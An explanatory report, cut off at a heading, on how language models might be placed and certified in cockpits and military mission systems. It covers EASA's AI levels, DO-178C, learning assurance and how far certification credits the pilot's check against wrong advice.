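# Human control and verification of language models in cockpits and military mission systems

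## Language models in cockpits and mission systems, and the human's place in them

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on text that produces its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Aircraft makers, air forces and start-ups want to use LLMs in cockpits and in military mission systems, which are the sensors, displays, communications and planning software that a crew or command post uses to do its task rather than to fly the aircraft. Proposed uses range from answering questions about the aircraft manual to drafting a course of action, a military plan that states which forces do what, when and how.

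Research on language models in civil aviation is recent. *Enhancing aviation safety with artificial intelligence* (Yiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 175 studies. The earliest to use a language model dates from 2022 and describes a system that answers questions about aviation safety. By 2024, about 28% of that year's 46 studies used language models. The review excludes papers that only proposed an idea, so these studies describe working models, though mostly laboratory ones.

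People in cockpits and command posts often have to decide within seconds or minutes, and aviation has long relied on a person to catch a machine's mistakes. Using an LLM in these settings raises the questions of what evidence would show that it is safe enough and whether the person who approves its output really controls it. Diplomats and military lawyers call this kind of control "meaningful human control", though the term's exact meaning is still disputed.

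### How a language model produces an answer

Suppose a pilot types a question about low oil pressure in the right engine. Software cuts the question into tokens and turns each into a list of numbers. The network passes these lists through many layers, each of which mixes information between the tokens, and ends with a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula known as the softmax converts the scores z into probabilities:

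p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The software then draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, until it draws a token that marks the end of the answer. T, the "temperature", is a setting that the operator chooses. If there were only two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the software would draw the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. Near zero, it draws the top token almost every time. This makes answers more repeatable but not more accurate, so the software repeats wrong answers too.

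The scores depend on the network's weights, often billions of numbers, which developers set in stages. First, they have the network predict each token in a very large body of text from the ones before it, and they adjust the weights to make the actual token more probable. Then they train it on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own answers, so that it follows instructions.

The first stage of training rewards likely text. True sentences are often likely ones, which is why these models get so much right. But the oil-pressure limit of one engine variant may occur in only a handful of documents, or in none that the developers collected, while sentences of the form "if oil pressure falls below so many psi, shut down the engine" are common. The model reproduces the form well but the number badly, and the prose is equally smooth whether or not the number is right. Engineers call such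 an error a hallucination. A human colleague who half remembers a figure usually hesitates, which warns the listener, but an LLM's wording gives no such dependable warning. Token probabilities only partly make up for this, because they measure how likely a wording is, and a correct fact that can be worded many ways can have a low probability in each of them.

### Documents and tools

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplies a language model with relevant text from documents to use in its answer. Before the flight, software splits the aircraft's manuals into passages and computes a vector, or list of numbers, for each. Passages on similar subjects have vectors that are close together. When the pilot asks about oil pressure, the software computes a vector for the question, finds the few passages with the nearest vectors, and adds them to the model's input with the question. The model uses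 those passages to write its answer, and the display can show the source page so that the pilot can check the answer.

For a fixed set of documents, this removes much of the trouble with rare numbers, but other errors remain possible. The search may return the procedure for a different engine variant, since the two read almost alike. Splitting the documents into passages may separate a step from the caution that applies to it. Someone may have forgotten to load the latest revision. Even when given the right passage, the model may combine two procedures into one list.

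Tool calls let a model do more than quote. The developer gives the model descriptions of certain functions, such as one that reads engine parameters. When the model writes a request in the agreed format, ordinary software runs the function and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. The model only writes text, and the surrounding software determines what that text can trigger. A function that reads the oil pressure can at worst mislead the crew, but one that loads a new route or closes a fuel valve changes what the aircraft does. Engineers therefore set an LLM's authority largely outside the model, by choosing which functions to connect and which approvals to require before each one runs.

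### Four degrees of authority

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a twin-engine airliner is in cruise when the crew gets a warning of low oil pressure in the right engine. Crews have a written checklist for this, which may end in shutting the engine down if the gauge confirms the warning.

A model with the least authority only finds the manual page and shows it. The pilot reads the checklist, looks at the gauge and decides. A wrong page wastes time, but the pilot has a fair chance of spotting the error by comparing the page's title with the warning on the display.

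A model with somewhat more authority might recommend that the pilot shut down the right engine and divert to a particular airport. The pilot still does everything by hand, but the recommendation depends on answers to questions the pilot would otherwise have worked through, such as whether a faulty sensor set off the warning. To check the advice properly, the pilot has to work through those questions anyway. Under time pressure, the pilot may not, and psychologists call the result automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to miss problems it does not flag, despite contrary evidence.

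The model may also prepare the action for the pilot to approve. It loads the new route into the flight management computer and sets up the shutdown steps, and the pilot starts them with one press. The pilot then has to judge a complete plan that could contain several errors at once, such as the wrong engine or an airport with a closed runway, and approving the plan takes far less time than checking it.

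Finally, the system may act while the pilot supervises. It brings the right-hand engine to idle, shuts it down, starts the diversion and reports each step, and the pilot can interrupt. An error takes effect unless somebody notices it, and if the system has picked the healthy engine, the pilot may have only seconds to do so.

Engineers and lawyers use three terms for these arrangements. A human is in the loop if the system's output takes effect only after a person approves it, as with the prepared shutdown. Finding a page and recommending an action also qualify, since nothing happens until the pilot acts. A human is on the loop if the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can intervene. A human is out of the loop if the system acts by itself and nobody can intervene.

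### EASA's AI Levels

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in the EU, divides authority more finely. Its March 2024 concept paper on machine learning defines authority as the ability to make decisions without needing the other team member's approval, and sets out three levels, each with two sub-levels. The engine warning in the last column below is not EASA's own example.

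| AI Level | What the system does | Authority of the end user | The engine warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, human augmentation | Supports the gathering and analysis of information | Full | Finds the manual page |
| 1B, human assistance | Supports decision-making | Full | Recommends a shutdown and a diversion |
| 2A, human-AI cooperation | Carries out actions automatically; the user directs the decisions | Full | Runs the shutdown steps once the pilot has decided on them |
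| 2B, human-AI collaboration | Decides and acts automatically under supervision | Partial | Picks the diversion airport and shares out the tasks with the pilot |
| 3A, safeguarded advanced automation | Decides and acts automatically; the user can override when safety requires it | Limited, upon alerting | Handles the failure; a remote operator receives an alert and may step in |
| 3B, non-supervised advanced automation | Decides and acts with no user involved | Not applicable | Handles the failure alone |

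The March 2024 paper gives guidance for Levels 1 and 2 only. EASA (2026) extended the draft guidance to Level 3 in a new issue of the concept paper, which it opened for comment in June. EASA (2026) also lists a Level 0 in a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. Level 0 covers systems that process information in the background, with no direct contact with the user and no link to any decision.

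An action that the system prepares and the pilot approves with a button is hard to classify in this scheme. EASA assigns Level 1B to a system that suggests a radio frequency for the pilot to validate, and Level 2A to an assistant that configures the aircraft for the approach, even if the pilot made the decision. A prepared engine shutdown resembles both. An applicant in doubt must assume the higher level, and must classify the system by the most it can do in any phase of flight.

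A more serious difficulty with the phrase "full authority" is that it covers both pilots who must approve an action and pilots who can only veto it. EASA also puts at Level 2A an automatic landing in which the system decides to continue at decision height (the point at which a crew must commit to the landing or break it off) and the pilot can still choose to go around. That pilot is on the loop and has very little time to intervene, whereas the pilot who must approve a prepared shutdown is in the loop, and nothing happens without the approval. Both have full authority under EASA's definition. The level therefore describes what the design allows the pilot to do, not whether a pilot can do it in the time available. EASA makes a similar point in its September paper, warning that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough and asking for a workable role with training, alerting, override and recovery.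 It adds that operators may trust a system's outputs too much or too little.

Level 2B matters most for ambitious uses of LLMs. EASA's example is a virtual co-pilot that talks with the pilot of a reduced-crew aircraft in natural language so that the two can revise their plans together. But EASA's March 2024 paper leaves generative models to later issues of the paper, so it describes a role that an LLM might fill without explaining how to get an LLM approved for it.

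### Verification and validation

Approval of any kind needs evidence. Engineers divide this evidence into verification, which shows that a system meets its stated requirements, and validation, which shows that those requirements are right for the intended use.

A requirement for the manual search might be that it returns the current checklist within two seconds for every warning the aircraft can display. A team can verify this by going through the list of warnings. But a system that passes every verification test may still leave crews slower in a real emergency than the printed handbook would, because of the time they spend reading the screen. Finding this out is validation, which requires pilots.

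Giving a model more authority makes both harder. A requirement such as "recommend the right action" can't be tested until someone defines the right action for each situation, and pilots can phrase a question in more ways than any test list can cover. EASA similarly says that the usual method of breaking a system's requirements down into requirements for its parts may not fully describe the behaviour of systems that learn from data.

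### What companies are building

Press coverage tends to group very different systems together. *AI Comes to the Cockpit* (Siff, 2026), an article in the magazine *FLYING*, covers Merlin Pilot, a virtual safety pilot that its maker wants to develop towards autonomous flight; Daedalean's PilotEye, which detects hazards by computer vision; and PlaneDNA, which digitises and analyses maintenance records. The article describes none of them as a language model that advises a pilot on an engine warning.

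Good test results for one kind of AI system are weak evidence about another, because their outputs have to be checked in different ways. A speech recogniser turns sound into words, and engineers can score it against a transcript. A vision system turns camera images into objects or positions, such as another aircraft or the edge of a runway, and engineers can test it against labelled pictures. A flight-control network turns sensor readings into commands to the control surfaces many times a second. Its output is a few numbers, which a simpler device can hold within limits. An LLM takes in and produces free-form text, and often there is no single correct answer to compare its output with. When these systems work in a chain, one system's error can pass to the next. For example, if a speech recogniser mishears "right" as "left", the LLM receives a well-formed question about the wrong engine.

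A system also doesn't need language to have authority to act. EASA's concept paper includes an auto-taxi system from Boeing among its use cases. Inside Unmanned Systems' *EASA Discusses Autonomous Operations in New Artificial Intelligence Paper* describes the system as carrying out a taxi plan, detecting obstacles with lidar (ranging by laser) and reacting to them, while the crew monitors it and can disconnect it at any time. This is a clear case of a human on the loop. Some systems that contain an LLM, meanwhile, don't advise anyone. One study in the review by Yiu and colleagues retrained a language model on eye-tracking data to classify an operator's workload, with an accuracy of 87.3%.

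The most prominent recent agreement is between Airbus and Mistral AI, a French developer best known for its language models. Airbus announced it on 28 May 2026 (Airbus, 2026). Airbus will buy licences for Mistral's whole product range, run the models on its own premises or in trusted clouds, and gain access to Mistral's researchers and some influence over what they develop next. The uses they name are technical documentation for aircraft and helicopters, support for engineers during design, testing and certification, and military applications such as cyber investigation and a coding assistant. Some of this work has already begun, but Airbus does not specify which parts.

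Plans for on-board use are much less definite. Airbus speaks of "exploring deployment" on spacecraft and aircraft, and its one example is automatic object recognition, which it says could contribute to situational awareness and flight safety. Object recognition is a vision task, so the announcement does not commit Airbus to putting a language model in a cockpit. Aviation Week's *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance* reports that an Airbus specialist has since named pilot assistance among the initial applications, but that term could cover both a tablet tool for searching manuals and a system that takes actions.

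Guillot (2026), in *Dassault Aviation a testé deux IA souveraines à bord du Rafale*, reported on 22 September that Dassault Aviation had tested two new AI algorithms in flight on its Rafale fighter, one developed by its own engineers and one with cortAIx, the AI accelerator of the electronics group Thales. Dassault called both mature enough to be eligible for the next versions of the aircraft, but eligibility does not mean that it has selected them or that squadrons fly with them.

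Guillot does not identify either algorithm as a language model, and Dassault did not disclose what functions it had tested. *Dassault Aviation and cortAIx sign a strategic partnership for a sovereign AI* (2025) promises "controlled and supervised AI" for defence aeronautics, and Guillot reports that the partnership covers observation, analysis of the situation, decision-making, planning and control of the action. An LLM could contribute to some of these, but other techniques could do all of them. The Rafale tests show that AI software has flown on a front-line fighter type, but they are not evidence about language models unless Dassault discloses more.

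Two experimental military projects in the United States are closer to the subject. Stanford University and the Air Force have worked on an assistant for pilots, and the Air Force's DASH experiments have given AI tools to battle managers, the officers who direct aircraft and weapons in a fight.

On the civil side, a cockpit decision aid called FOR-DEC AI was one of ten finalists, from fifty entries, in a competition EASA held at its AI conference in Cologne in September 2026. It is named after a decision checklist used by European crews: facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution, check. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that the software helps crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty, and that its maker, Kairós Aeroespacial, wants crews to be able to trace the software's reasoning. "The pilot remains the decision-maker," the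 company says. As described, the product would be at Level 1B. AVweb does not say whether the product contains a language model, and it reports no trial of how crews make decisions when using it.

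## What civil certification would require of a language model

Civil authorities certify an aircraft, not the technology inside it. The applicant, usually the manufacturer, has to show what happens to the aircraft and its occupants when each onboard system fails or gives wrong output. The evidence required for a cockpit language model therefore depends first on the harm a wrong answer could cause, and second on how the model works.

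### From hazard to probability target

An applicant begins with a functional hazard assessment. Engineers list the aircraft's functions, work out how each could fail, and trace the effect in each phase of flight. They treat the loss of a function separately from an undetected error, because the error is often worse. A crew will switch to another altimeter if one goes blank, but may descend into a hill if the altimeter reads 1,000 feet too high.

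Engineers call the effect of a failure on the aircraft and its occupants a failure condition. The rules for large aeroplanes divide conditions that affect safety into four grades. A minor condition slightly reduces safety margins or slightly increases the crew's workload. A major condition significantly reduces safety margins or significantly increases the crew's workload. A hazardous condition leaves the crew too overloaded to do their tasks reliably, or kills or seriously injures a few occupants. A catastrophic condition kills many people, usually with the loss of the aircraft.

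More severe failure conditions must be rarer. Under paragraph 25.1309 of the European and US rules and its accompanying guidance, the average probability per flight hour should be no more than about 10⁻⁵ for a major condition, 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous one and 10⁻⁹ for a catastrophic one. No single failure may cause a catastrophic condition, however unlikely the failure.

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from accident records. When regulators chose it, large aeroplanes had roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of those, or one per ten million hours (10⁻⁷). Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could destroy it and divided this rate equally among them: 10⁻⁷ / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

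### From probability target to software level

Engineers can estimate a hydraulic pump's failure rate from records of how pumps wear out in service. Software does not wear out, but a design error causes a failure whenever the triggering conditions arise, and nobody knows beforehand how often that will be. Measuring the failure rate by testing alone would take far more hours than any aircraft programme can fly.

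Authorities therefore ask for a design assurance level (DAL) for conventional software, rather than a failure rate. The DAL runs from A, the strictest, to E, and sets how rigorously the developer must work. The worst failure condition to which the software could contribute determines the level. DO-178C, an industry standard called ED-12C in Europe, lists objectives for each level.

| Worst failure condition | Target per flight hour | DAL | Objectives in DO-178C | Code that the tests must exercise |
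|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 | Each condition, shown to change its decision by itself |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 | Each outcome of every decision |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 | Every statement |
| Minor | No strict target | D | 26 | No requirement |
| No safety effect | None | E | 0 | No requirement |

At the stricter levels, these objectives require the developer to derive high-level software requirements from the system's requirements, break them down into low-level requirements, and write source code from those. The developer must also trace each requirement to code and a test, and each piece of code back to a requirement.

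The last column of the table is structural coverage. The team writes its tests from the requirements and then measures which parts of the code those tests have run, mainly to find unintended functions. Suppose a program contains the instruction "if oil pressure is below the limit and the engine is running, show the warning". If no test ran the program with the engine stopped, either a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code does something that nobody asked for.

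### Where a language model fails DO-178C

The program that runs a language model is short, and a competent team could write it to DO-178C and trace every line to a requirement. But that code contains nothing about oil pressure, for example. The model's ability to handle a question on that subject depends on its weights, and nobody can identify which weights implement a given requirement or work out what their values should be. DO-178C has objectives for parameter files that control a program's behavior, but meeting them requires someone to specify the correct contents.

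*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer of Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, describes why neural networks in general are difficult to certify. In their account, a network's intended behaviour emerges from training instead of from written "shall" statements, so there are no written requirements to break down in the usual way. Human readers also cannot interpret the numbers in the network, so they cannot trace requirements through to the implementation.

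Structural coverage fails differently, because it becomes too easy to achieve. Every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can achieve 100% coverage. Some language models send each token through only part of their weights, but one prompt still runs practically all the code. An applicant could meet the objective with one prompt about oil pressure and learn nothing about how the model will answer any other.

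Randomness is a smaller obstacle than people often suppose. EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, a page on the working group that writes the European standard for machine learning, describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". Bezzecchi and colleagues disagree, arguing that a trained network responds consistently to similar inputs. Neither description fully fits a language model. A low temperature, on fixed software and hardware, makes its answers to the same wording largely repeatable, but it may answer differently if the pilot rephrases the question. DO-178C's test objectives offer little help in choosing which phrasings to try.

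Most of these demands do not apply at DAL D, where the standard requires no structural coverage and no review of source code against low-level requirements. The developer must still specify what the software has to do and test each requirement. This is difficult for a model that takes free text, but feasible for one that only picks a page for each of a few hundred known warnings. A narrow language model at DAL D might therefore come close to meeting DO-178C as written, but the authorities do not consider that sufficient for systems that learn from data. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes in *Technical Discipline*, a page on its chief scientific adviser for machine learning, that the safety assurance of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

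### Learning assurance and the operational design domain

EASA replaces the trace from requirement to code with learning assurance, which requires evidence about the data, the training and the trained model. The developer has to show, with adequate confidence, that it has found and corrected the errors in the learning process and that the model performs as required on inputs it was not trained on.

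Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements going down one side and tests coming up the other. EASA adds another V for the learning, which makes a W. The developer specifies what the data must contain, collects and labels it, and splits it into sets for training, validation and testing. It trains the model on the ground, freezes it and measures its performance on the independent test set. It must also quantify generalisation, meaning how far performance on new inputs might fall short of performance in testing. Then it moves the frozen model to the aircraft's computer and shows that the move has not degraded the model's behaviour.

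These requirements all depend on the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which the learned component has to work. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) points out that EASA uses the term more narrowly than car makers do. EASA calls the conditions for the whole system the operational domain and reserves ODD for the learned component. The developer must state the ranges and distributions of that component's operating parameters in finer detail. The ODD determines what data the developer must collect, and an assessor can use it to look for gaps in that data.

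Werner and colleagues tried their method on a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress a very large table of precalculated advice. The method suits this system because the inputs are quantities like the distance and speed of another aircraft. A developer can state a range for each and check whether the data cover it.

Language has no such axes, so nobody can give the range and distribution of all the questions a pilot might type about oil pressure, or show that a test set covers them. A start-up building a cockpit assistant will also usually begin with a model that another company trained, and the start-up can't document or correct training data it has never seen. The developer could get around the ODD problem by taking the warning code directly from the aircraft and letting the model choose only from an approved list of pages. The ODD would then be a list, and the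 developer could test every entry. But a lookup table could do the same job, so there would be little reason to use a model.

Even for systems that suit its method, EASA will initially accept learned components only below DAL B and only if the developer trains them offline by supervised learning, Bezzecchi and colleagues report. In supervised learning, each example comes with its correct answer. Neither predicting the next token in raw text nor training on ratings of the model's own answers is supervised learning in the usual sense.

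### What EASA has proposed so far

In its March 2024 concept paper, EASA assigned language models to "hybrid AI", a category for systems that combine learning with logic or other approaches. This classification is odd, since a language model is a deep neural network, but it explains why the paper's guidance, which covers only machine learning and deep learning, does not extend to language models. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides by Waller, EASA's representative in Southeast Asia, still lists language models as an example of hybrid AI.

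EASA took its first step from guidance towards rules on 10 November 2025, when it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. The NPA proposes detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness and covers supervised and unsupervised learning at Levels 1 and 2. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) gives the comment period as three months. *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (Aviación al Día, 2025) reports that EASA anticipates later extending the framework to generative models, reinforcement learning and knowledge-based systems.

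The NPA is a generic framework, and a cockpit product would also need changes to the rules for its own part of aviation. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, EASA's terms of reference for this rulemaking, lists the regulations the agency intends to amend, including those on initial airworthiness, air operations and aircrew. EASA planned a second NPA for 2026 to propose these changes. Its paper for the September conference of Asian and Pacific authorities lists the first NPA among its recent work but not the second. So Europe has a proposal for AI in aviation but no finished rule, and the proposal excludes language models for now.

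The proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper adds Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit rules and facts. EASA took comments on it until 12 August 2026 and describes it as the last concept paper in its current AI roadmap. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal blog post about the opening chapters, reports that language models are now in scope and that EASA would consider off-the-shelf models if the applicant keeps to strict limits on criticality and evaluates performance carefully.

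If that summary is right, an applicant might no longer need to document how someone else trained the model, which would remove one of the largest obstacles to certification. But a blog post is weak evidence for such an important point, and Issue 03 is still a draft of non-binding guidance.

mefby also describes a proposal that EASA calls net safety benefit. If an AI system demonstrably makes operations safer overall, an EASA board could lower its required assurance level by one step, though not for catastrophic failure conditions and not below a fixed floor. A function at DAL B could then drop to C, where EASA already accepts some learned components. Certification has traditionally considered only what happens when a system fails, so this would be a real change. It would also require a developer to prove the benefit, which for an advisory system means experiments with pilots.

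### The industry standard: ED-324 and ARP6983

EUROCAE and SAE International, which write standards for the aviation industry, have had a joint committee on AI since 2019. Its main project is a document numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The European and US authorities both accept DO-178C as a way to comply with their rules, and the committee hopes they will accept the new document in the same way for machine learning.

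The standard is late. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE to the FAA, reported about 1,800 comments from SAE's first ballot and a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE now lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026.

The first edition will cover models that learn by supervised training and do not change in service, up to DAL C. If the hazard assessment results in DAL A or B, the applicant can't use the standard. EUROCAE also plans a report on reinforcement learning for June 2027, but it lists no coming document specifically on generative models.

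The standard also leaves out human factors, which EUROCAE is covering in a separate draft report. For a cockpit adviser, this omission may matter more than the limit on DAL. A developer could follow the standard to show how often its model finds the right checklist and still have no evidence about whether pilots notice when it finds the wrong one.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA objects to the draft's emphasis on the development process and would prefer to judge the finished model. It wants applicants to set requirements for characteristics such as expected error, confidence, completeness of the data, and sensitivity, which is how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. Sensitivity is a useful measure only if similar inputs should produce similar outputs, so it is hard to apply to language models, even though the FAA's approach puts less weight on their training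 history. If a pilot changes "right engine" to "left engine" in a question, the whole answer should change, but it should stay the same if the pilot rewords the question completely without changing its meaning. An applicant would first have to define which differences between two sentences matter.

### The FAA's case-by-case route

The FAA has no equivalent of EASA's rulemaking. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, a 31-page document according to Military Aerospace's *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, the FAA favours existing certification processes, small steps and low-criticality functions. It also distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service, and will begin with learned AI. A frozen language model would count as learned. None of the roadmap's principles, as Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise them, is specific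 to generative models. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no draft policies on 28 September 2026.

Applicants with novel technology instead negotiate an "issue paper", which records how one project will show compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, did this for a function called Recommended Cruise Level, in which a small neural network replaces a slow calculation and suggests the best cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins gave the FAA test results and descriptions of the network, its ODD, and its training data and process. The FAA agreed that this kind of evidence could satisfy its requirements and approved the issue paper. It held the network to the usual rigour even though the network was only one part of a larger program.

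The FAA and Collins classified the function as DAL D because it only gives recommendations and the pilot is always in the loop. A language model developer could cite this as a precedent for getting a learned component approved under existing US rules, one project at a time. But Collins can compare its network's recommended altitude with the output of the original calculation, and there is no such reference for a language model's explanation of an emergency procedure.

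### Does the EU AI Act rule out language models?

*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), a paper from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, states that the EU's AI Act currently rules out large language models for safety-critical systems because they hallucinate. If this were true, there would be little point in asking how EASA might approve one.

The text of the Act does not support the claim. Article 5 lists the prohibited uses of AI, such as social scoring, and none of them concerns the type of model in a safety system. The Digital Omnibus, an EU regulation amending the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, mentions two new prohibitions, which concern intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

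The Act instead classes many safety components as high-risk, so a company may sell them if it meets requirements such as those on data, accuracy, robustness and human oversight. A model that often hallucinates might fail the accuracy requirement, as might any other inaccurate system. The Act's chapter on general-purpose models, which include most large language models, places duties on their developers but does not forbid using the models in safety systems.

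In aviation, even the EU AI Act's high-risk requirements do not apply directly. For products with their own long-standing safety law, the original version of Article 2(2), which ETO Agora reproduces, applied only Articles 6(1), 102 to 109 and 112, plus Article 57 under certain conditions. The amended version in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) adds Article 60a, extends the range to Articles 102 to 112, and also applies Articles 58 and 59 conditionally. Neither version includes Articles 8 to 15, which contain the high-risk requirements. The aviation entry in the 2024 annex is narrower still, referring to the design and production of unmanned aircraft.

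For crewed aircraft, Article 108 of the AI Act obliges the European Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes rules under the EU's civil aviation regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the amendments, explains that the Omnibus extends this duty to more of the Commission's rule-making powers and leaves aviation's existing authorities and approval procedures in place. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to the high-risk requirements.

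The claim is therefore legally wrong but close to true in practice, because EASA has no finished guidance for approving a language model in a safety function. The distinction matters because EASA can revise its own guidance, as it seems to be starting to do in Issue 03, while only the EU's legislators could lift a statutory ban.

### Wrong checklist advice, worked through

Suppose the twin-engine airliner from the first section warns of low oil pressure in the right engine, but the model names the left one. In one design, the model can read documents and engine data and display text but can't operate anything. In another, it sets the switches itself while the pilot supervises.

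If nobody catches the error, the outcome is the same whether the pilot or the software moved the switches. The healthy left engine stops, and the right one keeps running without enough oil and may fail too. An analyst has to consider the worst reasonably foreseeable outcome, which here is a twin-engine aircraft with no thrust, possibly far from an airport. That is a catastrophic failure condition, so in both designs the target is 10⁻⁹ and the software needs DAL A.

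The designs differ only when the analyst gives credit for the pilot's check. EASA's guidance on paragraph 25.1309 lets an applicant assume that the crew will act correctly if they can deal with the failure in time, without neglecting other safety tasks or needing exceptional skill or strength. The applicant must also consider what information the crew has and how complicated the action is. If the task is judged reasonable, the applicant may treat correct action as certain in a numerical analysis.

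| Design | With credit for the pilot's check | Without credit |
|---|---|---|
| Displays advice only | Minor, DAL D: the pilot sees that the advice contradicts the warning and opens the printed checklist | Catastrophic, DAL A |
| Prepares the switches for the pilot to approve | Minor, DAL D: the pilot spots the wrong engine and cancels | Catastrophic, DAL A |
| Sets the switches while the pilot supervises | Hazardous, DAL B: the engine has already stopped and the pilot has to restart it | Catastrophic, DAL A |

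These classifications are illustrative. A real assessment would depend on the aircraft, and an authority might grade the last design differently if the engine restarts quickly, but the overall pattern would hold. The pilot's check lowers the software's level by three for the read-only aid, from A to D, but by one at most for a system that has already acted. EASA does not yet accept learned components at the level that remains in the second case.

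An applicant who assumes that pilots always catch the model's error would calculate a rate of zero wrong shutdowns, however often the model is wrong. Some invented numbers show how far off that can be. Suppose crews get this warning once in 100,000 flight hours and the model names the wrong engine once in 1,000 answers. The wrong advice then appears 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁸ times per flight hour, which is ten times the limit of 10⁻⁹ for a catastrophic condition. If pilots catch nine errors in ten, the rate of wrong shutdowns falls to 10⁻⁹, which just meets the limit. If they catch only half, the rate is 5 × 10⁻⁹, five times the limit.

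### For and against crediting the pilot

Aviation already depends on this kind of credit. Certification assumes that crews will respond correctly to engine failures, fires and many lesser faults, and no aircraft could meet the rules otherwise. The pilot in the example also has independent information, since the warning display and the gauge both point to the right engine. Airline procedures commonly require both pilots to confirm the engine before either shuts it down. If authorities gave no credit for any of this, a tablet displaying the printed checklist would also need DAL A, because it too could display the wrong page.

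EASA takes a related view of AI tools that approved organisations use in their work. In its September paper, it suggests that such a tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without verifying it, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

"Fully and independently" is a demanding standard, however, and a pilot who reads a persuasive explanation before looking at the gauge may not meet it. The pilot will probably also check less carefully after months of correct answers, so a more accurate model could weaken the check that its low classification depends on. Checking also takes time, and pilots have the least time in emergencies, when wrong advice does the most harm. The 737 MAX is the best-known case of a safety assessment that assumed crews would respond faster and more reliably than some could.

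Recommended Cruise Level is a weak precedent here. A poor altitude suggestion mostly wastes fuel, and air traffic control normally has to clear the aircraft to the new level, so the function would have a low classification even if pilots accepted every suggestion without thinking. When engine advice is wrong, the pilot's check is nearly the only thing that keeps the condition minor rather than catastrophic.

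The credit is easiest to defend when the aid is read-only, its procedure requires the crew to consult the gauge and the printed checklist before they touch anything, and the developer has shown in trials that crews under time pressure do so. An approval button alone does not justify the credit. Evidence from such trials fits under the existing paragraph 25.1302, which requires cockpit equipment to suit the crew's tasks and let them manage errors. EASA also advises authorities to ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal as well as normal operations.

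### The electronic flight bag route

A language model could be used in the cockpit without any of this certification. Most airline pilots carry an electronic flight bag (EFB), usually a tablet, for manuals, charts and calculations. If the EFB is portable, its applications are not part of the aircraft's certified design, so DO-178C does not apply to them. The airline assesses the software, trains crews and writes procedures for using it, under the aviation authority's oversight.

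European rules divide these applications into two types. A Type A application has no effect on safety even if it malfunctions or the crew misuses it. A Type B application can cause at most a minor failure condition, and it must not replace or duplicate any system or function that the airworthiness, airspace or operating rules require. Commercial airlines need their authority's approval to use Type B applications. The US system is similar.

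A search tool that shows pages from the operations manual fits this route fairly well if the crew can still open the approved document without it. An application that writes its own emergency checklist is harder to fit, because its developer would have to argue that a wrong step causes a minor failure condition at worst. That argument again depends on credit for the pilot's check.

Take-off calculators show how far authorities will accept this argument. Pilots use these EFB applications to work out take-off speeds and engine thrust, and a wrong figure can put an aircraft off the end of the runway. The applications still count as Type B, largely because procedures require the crew to cross-check, typically by having each pilot do the calculation separately and compare the results. This catches many typing errors, since two people seldom make the same slip. It would protect much less against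 a language model's errors, because two pilots who ask the same model about the same warning may well get the same wrong answer, and their agreement would give them false confidence.

The EFB route does not cover a model that operates cockpit switches. Authorities let some tablets receive data from the aircraft, but the connection needs airworthiness approval, and the tablet must not be able to interfere with certified systems. A model that shuts down an engine performs an aircraft function, so its developer would have to certify it as part of the aircraft.

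The route may also become more restrictive for advisory tools. EASA intends to amend several regulations for AI, including the air operations regulation, which contains the EFB rules. Until it does, an airline that wants a language model on its pilots' tablets can base its case on rules that regulators wrote for document viewers and calculators, and its own safety assessment will be the main evidence that the worst outcome is minor.

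## What military rules require of the human and of the test programme

Military aircraft and command posts mostly fall outside civil certification, and defence ministries approve their own equipment under their own rules. For safety, a ministry has to determine whether a system could kill or injure someone by accident, for example because software misreads a coordinate and a missile hits the wrong house. It also has to determine whether people control the use of force, which means that they decide whom to attack and answer for those decisions. That control may be inadequate even when nothing malfunctions, for example if an officer only glances at a model's list of proposed targets before approving a strike, and the missile hits the intended house.

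### How MIL-STD-882E grades software

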